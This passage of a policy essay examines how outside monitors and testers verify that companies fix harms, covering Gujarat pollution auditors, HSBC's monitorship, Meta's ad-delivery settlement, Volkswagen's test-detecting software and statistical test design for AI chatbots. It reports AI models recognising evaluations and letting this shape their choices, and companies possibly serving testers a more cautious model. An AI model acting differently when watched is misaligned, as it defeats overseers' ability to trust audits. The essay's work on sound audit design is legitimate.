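Companies draw up the lists of candidates, so a monitor who wants more appointments has a reason to be lenient. But a monitor who bills by the hour also has a reason to keep finding things to investigate. The two-year employment ban stops a company from rewarding its own monitor with a job, but other companies can still notice how severe the monitor was. Prosecutors can reject a candidate who seems too lenient, which provides some protection.

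No experiment has tested how much this matters for corporate monitors. The closest evidence comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, at 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories. Each plant was supposed to hire an auditor to measure its pollution in three seasons a year and report to the regulator. Doing this properly at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, or $800, but plants reported paying an average of 24,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

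The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
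4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors, to find out how honestly those auditors were reporting.

| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
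|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29 percent | About 5 percent |

At the plants that hired their own auditors, the engineers found illegal levels of airborne particles in 59 percent of readings, while the auditors reported them in only 7 percent. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

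Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

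The size of the improvement is uncertain because a few extremely high readings at plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers limited the influence of the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They also can't say which part of the new system mattered most. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as their pay depended on accuracy, but that change applied to every assigned auditor at once, so it is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison.

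Honest reports probably reduced pollution only because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. A company would have much less reason to change if honest reports went to an official who never acted.

The Justice Department's procedure lacks most of the changes the researchers made in Gujarat. The company draws up the list of candidates and pays the monitor, and nobody routinely repeats a sample of the monitor's checks. Corporate monitors are often prominent lawyers with valuable reputations, so they are probably less biased than auditors who earned a few hundred dollars for a report. But the risk of losing their licenses for false reports hadn't kept the Gujarat auditors honest.

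### Police departments under consent decrees

US police departments provide the most evidence on what happens under monitors. Since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to sue them over a pattern of civil-rights violations, and many of these cases end in a consent decree with a monitor. In *Police Consent Decrees and Civil Rights Litigation* (2017), Powell, Meitl and Worrall studied 23 places that came under federal oversight and estimated that civil-rights suits fell by between 23 and 36 percent. Suits are an imperfect measure of misconduct, though, because they also depend on whether victims can find a lawyer.

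*Going Local* (Goh, 2020) examined killings by police. Federal investigations alone made no detectable difference, but consent decrees with court-appointed monitors were associated with 29 percent fewer deaths. This is the best sign that monitors themselves may help. However, monitors were not assigned at random, and cities that accept one may have leaders who already want reform. Killings may also have been unusually frequent just before the government intervened, in which case they would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

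Federal pressure can also make a police department do less of its job. Devi and Fryer (2020), in *Policing the Police*, found that crime generally fell after the government opened an investigation. But in five cities where the investigation followed a widely publicized incident of deadly force, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years. Their leading explanation is that officers suddenly did much less policing. In Chicago, contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90 percent in the month after the investigation was announced. These are effects of investigations rather than of monitors, but they are a reason to measure whether an organization under scrutiny does less of its job, as well as whether it causes less harm.

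### HSBC's monitor and the secret report

The evidence about companies is weaker. Shirley's study of criminal settlements covered too few monitors to settle the question. A single monitorship, even one as well documented as HSBC's, has no comparison group.

HSBC's 2012 agreement over money laundering required a monitor for five years, and Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor, began work as the monitor in 2013. In 2014 the bank reported spending $750 million to $800 million a year on compliance and risk, according to a press report that Arlen and Kahan cite.

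Judge John Gleeson approved the agreement in July 2013. In *DPA Discounts*, Haugh and McCartney describe him as reluctant to accept terms he considered lenient, but aware that he had only a limited role in supervising such agreements. He still insisted on following how HSBC and the prosecutors carried out this one, and later had the government file the monitor's first annual report with the court.

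The public saw only a short summary, which prosecutors filed in April 2015. Cherkasky had found progress but thought it was too slow, and he criticized the bank's technology and parts of its culture. Hubert Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer in Pennsylvania, then wrote to Judge Gleeson asking for the full report, which ran to about 1,000 pages. In January 2016 Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version.

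HSBC and the Justice Department appealed. They argued that criminals could use the report to find weak points in the bank's defenses, and that employees would be less open with a monitor whose findings might become public. In July 2017 an appeals court ruled that the public had no right to the report as a court record. It also held that Gleeson had no power to supervise the agreement without some sign of misconduct by the prosecutors. BuzzFeed News later sought the report under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 2024 another appeals court told a lower court to reconsider whether releasing parts of a monitor's report would do real harm.

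Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a bank misses suspicious payments would help money launderers. But publishing how many weaknesses the monitor found, and how many the bank had fixed, would carry much less risk. Without at least that much information, outsiders can't tell whether a monitorship is working.

The public evidence on the outcome is mixed. HSBC told investors in early 2016 that the monitor had not certified the bank's compliance program and had significant concerns about the pace of improvement. Prosecutors let the agreement expire on schedule in December 2017 and dropped the charges. In 2021 Britain's financial regulator fined HSBC £64 million for weaknesses in how it detected suspicious transactions between 2010 and 2018, a period that includes the entire monitorship. The bank could still have improved a great deal despite serious weaknesses, and nobody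 knows how it would have done with the same regulators but no monitor.

### When a monitor is worth the cost

Arlen and Kahan, two law professors at New York University, think prosecutors have imposed monitors and other internal reforms too readily. They argue that if fines are high enough, most companies will improve their controls to avoid them. Fines may not work when managers personally benefit from weak controls, perhaps because they want rapid growth or dislike being questioned by compliance officers. A larger fine falls mostly on shareholders, so it may not change what these managers do. A monitor can help in such a company because the monitor can see its controls and doesn't share the managers' interests.

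Their example is Volkswagen, where engineers installed software that lowered the cars' emissions during official tests. Senior managers who wanted to run the world's largest car company may have had little interest in looking for such software, even though finding it would have saved shareholders money.

Regulators can't easily identify such companies in advance, but prosecutors learn a lot about a company's managers while investigating a crime. By the same reasoning, Arlen and Kahan wouldn't normally impose reforms where a controlling shareholder has enough at stake to make managers behave. For example, they doubt that the reforms at the casino company Las Vegas Sands were justified, because one family owned 53 percent of it. They are also skeptical of reforms where managers promptly investigated and reported the crime, or where the company has a new owner. For companies too poor to pay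 an adequate fine, they prefer rules that apply to everyone in advance, because prosecutors can impose monitors only on companies they have already caught.

The exception for controlling shareholders fits some technology companies badly. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta but owns well under a fifth of its shares, so other shareholders bear most of any fine. The argument also assumes that fines are high enough. If they are too low, as in the model by Admati and colleagues, shareholders may want weak controls too, and a monitor could still be useful.

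Arlen and Kahan reply that a single prosecutor shouldn't try to make up for weak laws one company at a time. Prosecutors know little about running a business, and some may accept a smaller fine in return for promises of reform because it lets them settle a prominent case quickly. Haugh and McCartney found that fines in foreign-bribery agreements were typically about 25 percent below the bottom of the official range, however culpable the company was. Because the discount varied so little, prosecutors seem to have applied it more out of habit than as a careful trade for reform.

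Companies object mainly to the cost and scope of monitorships. The mining and trading company Glencore, for example, had two monitors after its 2022 convictions for bribery and market manipulation. Its units spent $142 million on monitoring in 2023 and 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *Binance approaches deal with DOJ to drop outside monitor*. That is about 14% of the settlement, which Compliance Week puts at $1 billion. Companies also complain that monitors stray beyond the original offense, or recommend procedures that slow down ordinary work. These are fair objections to open-ended hourly billing, but whether a monitorship was worth its cost depends on how much harm it prevented, which nobody has measured.

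### Justice Department policy since May 2025

The Justice Department has largely accepted the companies' case. In the companion memo *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, Galeotti (2025) called monitors a "heavy-handed intervention" and told prosecutors to impose them only when necessary. They must first consider how seriously repeated misconduct would harm US interests, whether a regulator could do the monitor's job, what the company has already fixed, and whether it can test its own controls. The company, the monitor and the government must meet at least twice a year. Agreements with companies that cooperate should almost never last longer than three years.

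These rules discourage monitors from doing too much, but not from being lenient. Prosecutors now judge monitor candidates partly on whether their plans avoid unnecessary burdens on the company. This could save money but also favor candidates who promise to examine less.

The department also reviewed every existing monitorship and ended several early. Glencore's were due to run until 2026, but prosecutors ended them in March 2025, before the memos came out. In one of the two cases, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Notice Concerning Defendant's Monitor* (2025) cites the government's "sole discretion" and gives no specific reasons. Compliance Week suggests Glencore may have met its targets for improving compliance.

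By September 2025, the department had also released the bank NatWest and the shipbuilder Austal USA, according to PYMNTS's *Binance and Justice Department in Talks to End Oversight Requirement*. Both agreed to report more on their own compliance instead. Arlen and Kahan are doubtful about relying on a company's annual reports on itself, because prosecutors often lack the time and expertise to check them and may change jobs before the agreement ends.

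The cryptocurrency exchange Binance was negotiating a similar release that month, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025). It still had a monitor in May 2026, when the Treasury Department asked for records and staff interviews, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). But Binance had accepted separate monitors for the Justice Department and the Treasury, so the Treasury's request doesn't show whether prosecutors agreed to the release.

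Prosecutors had been requiring less monitoring even before the change of policy. According to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), between 59 and 73 percent of agreements and public decisions not to prosecute required either an independent monitor or self-reporting in 2019 to 2021. The share fell to 25 percent in 2022 and 23 percent in 2023, rose to 52 percent in 2024, and fell to 39 percent in 2025. These figures combine the two requirements, so they don't show how many companies had an independent monitor.

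Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* (2026) counted 205 corporations against which the administration had canceled enforcement it inherited. Jaeger (2026), in *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*, explains that the total includes investigations, lawsuits and earlier settlements, so it isn't a count of monitorships. Still, the count suggests that companies have less reason to expect prosecutors to enforce the agreements that remain.

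The May 2025 rules apply only to the Criminal Division, so they don't bind state attorneys general or the FTC, who together have brought most of the government cases against AI companies. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) sets out the Antitrust Division's own policy. Where a monitor works under a court order, ending the monitorship may require a judge's approval. The administration needed that approval for its deal to ease decades of oversight of the Teamsters union, according to Law360's *Teamsters Set To Shed Federal Monitors After Judge's OK*. A consent judgment is therefore a safer basis for a long monitorship than an agreement that prosecutors can end on their own.

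### What an AI company's monitor would need

A bank's monitor can learn a lot by reading policies, interviewing staff and sampling transactions. A chatbot's behavior can change overnight, so its monitor would also need a dated record of every version released to users, including the weights, instructions, filters and access rules. The company would have to keep old versions usable so that the monitor could check whether a harmful reply from March would still appear in June, and whether the company had fixed the fault. The monitor would also need notice of major changes, preferably before release, because an annual review might cover a model that is no longer in use.

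Conversation logs would let the monitor see what happens outside its own tests, such as how the chatbot replied to users who mentioned suicide and whether a promised alert reached a parent. The monitor should choose which conversations to examine, since the company could otherwise select the reassuring ones. But teenagers' conversations with a companion chatbot can be even more private than bank records. One safeguard would be to remove names and let the monitor read random samples only on the company's own computers.

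Lawyers could run such a monitorship, but they would need engineers to test the system and clinicians to judge replies on subjects such as self-harm. The testers should use ordinary accounts that the company can't recognize. Volkswagen's cars ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test, and an AI company could send known test accounts to a more cautious model. The monitor could detect this by comparing replies on ordinary accounts with replies from the version the company provided for monitoring.

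A settlement with a company that builds apps on another developer's model does not bind the developer, so the monitor may have no right to examine the model, and the developer could replace it at any time. The settlement could require the company's contract with the developer to provide access to the model and advance notice of changes to it, but a small customer might not have enough bargaining power to get those terms.

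The Criminal Division's budget rules would also work poorly at an AI company, because a monitor who had to wait for approval before each phase of work could miss the release of a new model. Prosecutors could avoid this by approving a fixed testing budget for every major release at the start of the monitorship.

Finding independent testers may be harder than paying for them. Many people who can test leading AI models have worked for the companies that make them, hope to, or depend on those companies for access. Officials could borrow from the Gujarat experiment by collecting the company's payments in a central fund, assigning qualified testing groups at random, and having a second group repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a chatbot test is cheap compared with sending a second team to inspect a bank, but the plan would work only if there were enough qualified groups to choose from.

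## How to test whether a system's behavior has changed

Even a well-qualified tester needs to know what result would count as a change. A fall in complaints isn't enough, and neither is a demonstration in which a new filter catches a few harmful replies. Behavior-change verification has to establish four things:

1. A baseline, meaning how often the deployed system caused the harm before the remedy.
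2. A lower rate of harm after the remedy, by more than luck would explain.
3. No shift of the harm to other users, topics or products.
4. Persistence through later updates.

Testers can easily lose their baseline, because a company that replaces a faulty model may delete the old one, and nobody can then measure how faulty it was. Regulators had the same problem after Tesla's recall. They counted 20 crashes but couldn't tell from that number whether the update had helped. Testers may also overlook a shift from one kind of harm to another, because they tend to look for the harm that led to the lawsuit. For example, a chatbot that stops giving dangerous answers about suicide might still give them about eating disorders.

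Meta's system for delivering housing ads shows how hard it is to establish all four. A settlement set numerical targets for the system, an outside firm checked its compliance every four months, and independent researchers ran their own tests.

### A fix that left ad delivery alone

Advertisers on Facebook choose who may see an ad (targeting), and Facebook's software then decides which of those people see it (delivery). Journalists reported in 2016 that advertisers could use the targeting tools to exclude users by race, and civil-rights groups sued.

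In March 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups for a little under $5 million. The company stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or ZIP code. It also changed its tool for finding users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored age, gender and ZIP code.

This fix dealt with targeting but not delivery. Facebook's software shows an ad to the people it predicts will respond, and those predictions can divide an audience by race or gender even when the advertiser wants to reach everyone. Researchers can detect this by running two ads with the same budget and targeting. If their audiences differ, the advertiser's choices can't be the reason.

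Imana, Korolova and Heidemann ran such a test on job ads in 2021, after the settlement. They advertised for delivery drivers at the pizza chain Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at the grocery service Instacart, whose drivers include many more women. The jobs required similar qualifications, but Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a more male audience.

The replacement tool had a similar problem. An earlier audit by Sapiezynski and co-authors, described in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), found that Special Ad Audiences still produced demographically biased audiences. A person's other data can reveal much about their gender or race, so the bias can persist without those labels. According to Claims Journal (2022), the Justice Department later acknowledged that the 2019 deal did not address ad delivery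 by machine learning.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 over how it delivered housing ads, and a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. Meta's revenue that year was about $117 billion, so it took in the amount of the penalty roughly every half-minute. Any change in its behavior therefore came from the settlement's other terms or from the publicity, not from the payment.

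Under those terms, Meta stopped offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and built the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. The system compares two shares for each demographic group. The eligible share is the group's portion of all the ad views that Meta delivered to the targeted users over the previous 30 days. The delivered share is the group's portion of the views of this particular ad. The "variance" between them, which is not the usual statistical variance, is half the sum of the differences:

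variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each account for 50 percent of eligible views, but men account for 40 percent of the ad's views and women for 60 percent. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 percent, so a tenth of the ad's views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

Meta corrects the imbalance through the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Each ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. VRS measures the variance periodically while an ad runs, then raises or lowers the bid for the next viewer. The software that chooses these adjustments doesn't receive the viewer's race or gender, but learns from past results which adjustments tend to reduce the variance. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and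 ZIP codes, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

### The targets and the reviewer

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets Meta had agreed to meet. They set the share of housing ads that must have a variance below 10 percent or below 5 percent, and the required shares differ slightly between ads with at least 300 views and ads with more than 1,000. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reviewed Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, but the Justice Department had to approve the choice.

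| Housing ads with more than 1,000 views | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10 percent or less | 91.7 percent | 95.5 percent | 95.1 percent |
| Variance by sex of 5 percent or less | 84.5 percent | 87.5 percent | 89.0 percent |
| Variance by estimated race of 10 percent or less | 81.0 percent | 82.9 percent | 85.5 percent |
| Variance by estimated race of 5 percent or less | 61.0 percent | 64.3 percent | 68.8 percent |

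Meta met every target in both periods. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers the later period, found no difference between Meta's calculations and its own. But Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, so it confirmed Meta's arithmetic but could hardly have detected a false count of who saw an ad. Although the settlement entitled the reviewer to any information necessary to verify compliance, Guidehouse had no data on individual users and had to create synthetic data to examine how the calculation worked.

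In its report on the first four months of 2024, Guidehouse found that Meta had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also labeled as job or credit ads, and that a software fault had made some of Meta's samples of eligible users too small. Meta still met the targets when Guidehouse recalculated the results, although its margin on one measure had been only 1.3 percentage points before any correction.

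Guidehouse accepted samples of 385 users as large enough, because a random sample of that size estimates a group's share to within about 5 percentage points. That margin is rather wide when one of the thresholds is itself 5 percent. But Meta usually requested 6,000 users and almost always received at least 4,500, which reduces the margin to about 1.5 points.

### What independent tests of the system found

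Guidehouse checked whether Meta met its targets but did not run the same ad with and without VRS. Imana and colleagues were able to do this because Meta applies VRS to any ad that the advertiser labels as housing. They ran identical ads with and without the label. Meta rejects housing ads that lack the label, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure gender, on audiences they had built from North Carolina voter records.

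The system did reduce variance. Variance by race was above 10 percent for all 18 ads without VRS and below 10 percent for all 18 with it. The gender results were less informative because 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5 percent without VRS. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the results of their own VRS ads. This makes the system look somewhat better than it was, because ads tend to be close to their own average. But the change in the hair-product ad's audience doesn't depend on the estimate. That audience was 60 to 65 percent Black without VRS and 43 to 44 percent with it.

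Ads with VRS also reached about 10 percent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12 percent more. The targets don't measure either change. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less often with VRS. An apartment ad might therefore reach a more balanced audience because fewer people in every group hear about the apartment. This was avoidable. When Imana and colleagues split an ad's budget equally among demographic groups and ran a separate campaign for each, the ads usually reached more people in every group than they did under VRS.

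Imana and colleagues also found ways for Meta to satisfy the targets without helping many people. The targets count views rather than viewers, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would have a perfect score by gender. Every ad also counts equally, however many views it gets. One of the race targets allows Meta to leave 19 percent of ads uncorrected. Using view counts from about 33,000 political ads, they calculated that if Meta chose the most-viewed ads, it could exclude 79 percent of all views. They have no evidence that Meta did this, but Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the view counts of ads that met the thresholds with those of ads that didn't.

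Meta had also voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, for which no court had set a target. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55 to 60 percent Black, much closer to the result without VRS than to the housing result. They tested only one ad on three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, this is a rare comparison of one company's system with and without a binding target, and the system did noticeably better with one.

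The settlement provided for court oversight through 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running at the same strength since then. An outsider could find out fairly cheaply by repeating the original experiment, which used 36 pairs of ads with budgets of $20 per ad, or $1,440 in total. The results would show whether the improvement depended on the oversight.

### Volkswagen's test mode

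Outside tests matter even more when a product can recognize an official one. Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015, with software that recognized the official emissions test. In that test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software checked the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. If these matched the test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it reduced them and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

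The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed this while trying to show European regulators that diesels could meet strict American limits. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads in 2013. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory.

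Volkswagen blamed the excess emissions on technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a recall to update the cars' software, which it told regulators would fix the problem. California tested repaired cars the following spring and found that emissions had fallen somewhat but were still far too high on the road. Its engineers also kept repeating one part of the laboratory test for longer than the official procedure, and emissions rose as the car ran. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, and in September 2015 the company admitted what the software did. When it pleaded guilty in 2017, it also admitted that employees had used updates to existing cars to make the software better at recognizing tests.

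A regulator that had only repeated the official test after the recall would have found the car clean, as before. Measurements in ordinary use and a laboratory test that departed from the published script exposed the fault. Testers of AI systems also need both kinds of evidence, even when nobody intends to cheat, because a model trained on conversations that resemble the test may do better in it than in ordinary use.

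An AI model may also notice a test without being programmed to. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers found signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

### How many tests are enough

If testers hold 300 conversations with a repaired chatbot and see no harmful replies, the true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily be missed in 300 tries. If the true rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce no failures 5 percent of the time is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about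 −3.

If testers run 300 conversations without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. That may not be low enough. If a million users a month have the kind of conversation that the testers tried, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 harmful conversations a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

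The same reasoning applies to a ceiling on errors, such as the 3 percent that Meta's age checks may miss among 13-to-15-year-olds, according to the digital-rights group EFF (2026). An observed rate of 2 percent looks like a pass, but whether it is one depends on the number of cases:

| Test cases | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 percent | 1.0 percent |
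| 500 | 10 | 2 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2 percent | 2.6 percent |

A system whose true error rate is exactly 3 percent would make ten or fewer errors in 500 cases about one time in nine, so ten errors in a test that size don't prove compliance. The same system would make 40 or fewer errors in 2,000 cases less than one time in 200.

An order also needs to state who has to prove what, because with small samples the side that has the burden of proof will usually lose. If the company must show that its error rate is below 3 percent, ten errors in 500 cases (2 percent) aren't enough to prove it. But if the regulator must show that the rate is above 3 percent, even 20 errors in 500 (4 percent) wouldn't establish a breach, because a system with a true rate of exactly 3 percent would make at least that many errors about one time in eight.

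Testers would need about 2,300 conversations with the old version of a system and another 2,300 with the new one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in an unwanted behavior from 2 percent of conversations to 1 percent. This is another reason to make companies keep the old version. If only a few hundred test conversations survive from before a remedy, testing the new version more cannot fully make up for the missing data.

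These calculations all assume that each test is independent. If testers write 100 prompts and run each one 20 times, they get 2,000 replies, but a chatbot that handles a prompt badly once will often do so again. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.5, the 2,000 replies contain about as much information as 190 independent ones. Writing more prompts would help much more than repeating the same ones.

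A company can also pass by trying repeatedly. If its system's true error rate is exactly at the ceiling, a properly designed test will pass it by luck at most 5 percent of the time, but over 14 attempts the chance of passing at least once could exceed 50 percent. A settlement should therefore require the company to report every test, including failures.

### Test cases and real use

A test with the wrong mix of cases can give the wrong answer, however large it is. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies in 0.5 percent of short conversations and 10 percent of long ones. If 5 percent of the test conversations are long, the overall failure rate will be just under 1 percent. But if 40 percent of conversations with users in crisis are long, the failure rate for those users is 4.3 percent. These figures are invented, but Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations.

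Testers can correct for this by testing short and long conversations separately and weighting the results by how common each is in real use. They should also report the worst group on its own. To weight the results properly, they need the company's usage records.

People who try to defeat a safeguard are especially hard to imitate in a test. According to EFF, the limits on errors in Meta's age checks exclude "method circumvention," so a 14-year-old who tricks the check would not count as an error, though many teenagers may get through that way. Meta could stay within the limits while many teenagers used adult accounts. A more realistic test would invite teenagers, with their parents' permission, to try to get past the check and count how many succeed.

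Tests can be only so realistic. Testers can't ethically try out a chatbot on a suicidal teenager, so they write the messages themselves or have another AI model write them. Those messages may not sound like a frightened child who has used the same chatbot for months. The ad experiment had a milder version of this problem because it used ads for hair products and golf rather than apartments. VRS probably treats housing ads in much the same way, but the experiment didn't show this directly.

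### What kind of access testers need

Testers can use the product as any customer would, inspect the company's logs, or work with the model itself. Each method can miss something that another would find.

| Access | What it shows well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What users get from the model, instructions and filters together | Rare failures, the cause of a failure, and what happens to users unlike the testers |
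| Logs of real use | How often failures happen, to whom, and in what kind of conversation | Anything the company didn't record or left out, and harm after the user logs off |
| The model | Whether the model itself changed, or only the filter around it | Faults in the filters, interface and age rules, and any difference between the tested version and the released one |

Tests of the public product are the hardest for a company to control, provided it can't identify the testers' accounts. Other people can also repeat them, which is why Imana and colleagues relied only on tools available to ordinary advertisers. But outsiders may not know which model wrote an answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, explains that when Claude Fable 5.2 blocks certain questions about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic sends the user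 an answer from an older model. A tester who counted only safe answers could credit the new model with the older model's replies.

This also makes it hard to tell whether an improvement will last. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than the previous version, although Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. The company may simply have stopped blocking harmless requests. An outsider who saw only the answers would have trouble distinguishing this from a weaker filter. They would have to rerun the harmful requests on both versions, if the old one were still available.

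Logs are the best way to find rare failures. A fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 would probably escape any test that outsiders could afford, but it would appear about ten times in a million logged conversations. Someone still has to recognize it. If a company searches its logs with the same software that failed to catch the harmful replies, it will miss them again, so reviewers should also read a random sample.

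Logs can also make a remedy look better than it is. If the most vulnerable users leave after a company restricts its chatbot, the rate of harmful conversations will fall even if the chatbot is no safer for those who remain, and the users who left may be worse off elsewhere. To test whether the chatbot itself has improved, reviewers can run old conversations through the new version and compare its replies with the originals. This works for the first reply but becomes less reliable after that, because a real user would have responded differently to a different answer.

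Testers with access to the model can find out why its behavior changed. They can switch off the filters and check whether the model still produces the harmful reply. If it does, the improvement depends entirely on the filters. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who can examine a model's internal workings, or retrain it slightly, will find faults they can't find by sending it prompts. Anthropic's reviewers used this kind of access to look for signs that Claude had recognized a test, but cheema complains that the company did not adequately estimate how much this recognition changed the model's behavior, which outsiders would need to know to judge the other test results.

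Outside evaluators of leading models often get partial access. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the model's ability to help with AI research. METR had access through a programming interface, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It refers readers to a later assessment for a broader understanding, because it had much more internal information for that one. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. That may be reasonable for a voluntary evaluation, but a court that wants to know whether a company has fixed a dangerous product shouldn't let the company edit the findings.

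METR also measured what the model could do rather than how often it harmed anyone, and it tested a snapshot from before the release. A test of a remedy has to cover the version that people use, so testers should repeat at least a short test whenever the company changes a chatbot's model, instructions or filters. A short test of 300 independent conversations could reliably detect an update that made the chatbot fail in 1 percent of conversations, but it would often miss one that made it fail in 0.1 percent, so testers would have to look for those rarer failures in the company's logs.

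## What the evidence implies for governing AI through liability

A company has little reason to test its chatbot after every update unless someone can order it to or make it pay when the chatbot fails. Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits to provide that pressure. Some would put lawsuits at the center of AI governance, some would rely on them mainly until regulation arrives, and others would protect developers from some suits in return for outside certification. Each position depends on assumptions about how companies respond to the prospect of paying, and past payouts offer a partial test of those assumptions.

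### Liability as the main tool

Weil assumes that companies respond to the costs they expect and that developers know better than regulators how to make their systems safer. If both assumptions are right, courts can make developers pay for all the harm they cause and leave them to find the cheapest way to prevent it. He also thinks strict liability is easier to apply than negligence, because a jury doesn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. Critics fear that strict liability would discourage useful AI, but Weil replies that governments can reward the benefits directly through grants, tax credits and prizes.

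Past payouts support the first premise only under some conditions. The best evidence for a rule like strict liability comes from workers' compensation, which pays without proof of fault and probably reduced deaths at work. But injured workers usually know they were hurt on the job. Under strict liability, people harmed by AI wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to know that an AI system was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out how it happened.

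The second premise is plausible, but a company that knows how to build a good safeguard may still fail to build one. OpenAI's parental alerts, for example, often failed to reach parents.

Weil accepts that lawsuits can't reach some harms. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them, and OpenAI rushes out an unsafe system to stay ahead. No court would hold Meta responsible for what OpenAI's system then did. Developers can also operate from countries where foreign judgments are hard to enforce. A treaty to enforce judgments across borders would help, but Weil doubts its feasibility, and Clearview's unpaid European fines suggest how much cross-border liability depends on one.

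### A wider duty of care and a malfunction rule

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan instead defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers. His central reason is that much of the benefit of AI goes to people who never pay the developer. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. Releasing it could prevent more attacks than it enables, but under strict liability the developer would pay for the attacks it enabled and get no credit for those it prevented. Under negligence, a jury can weigh the attacks prevented against those enabled.

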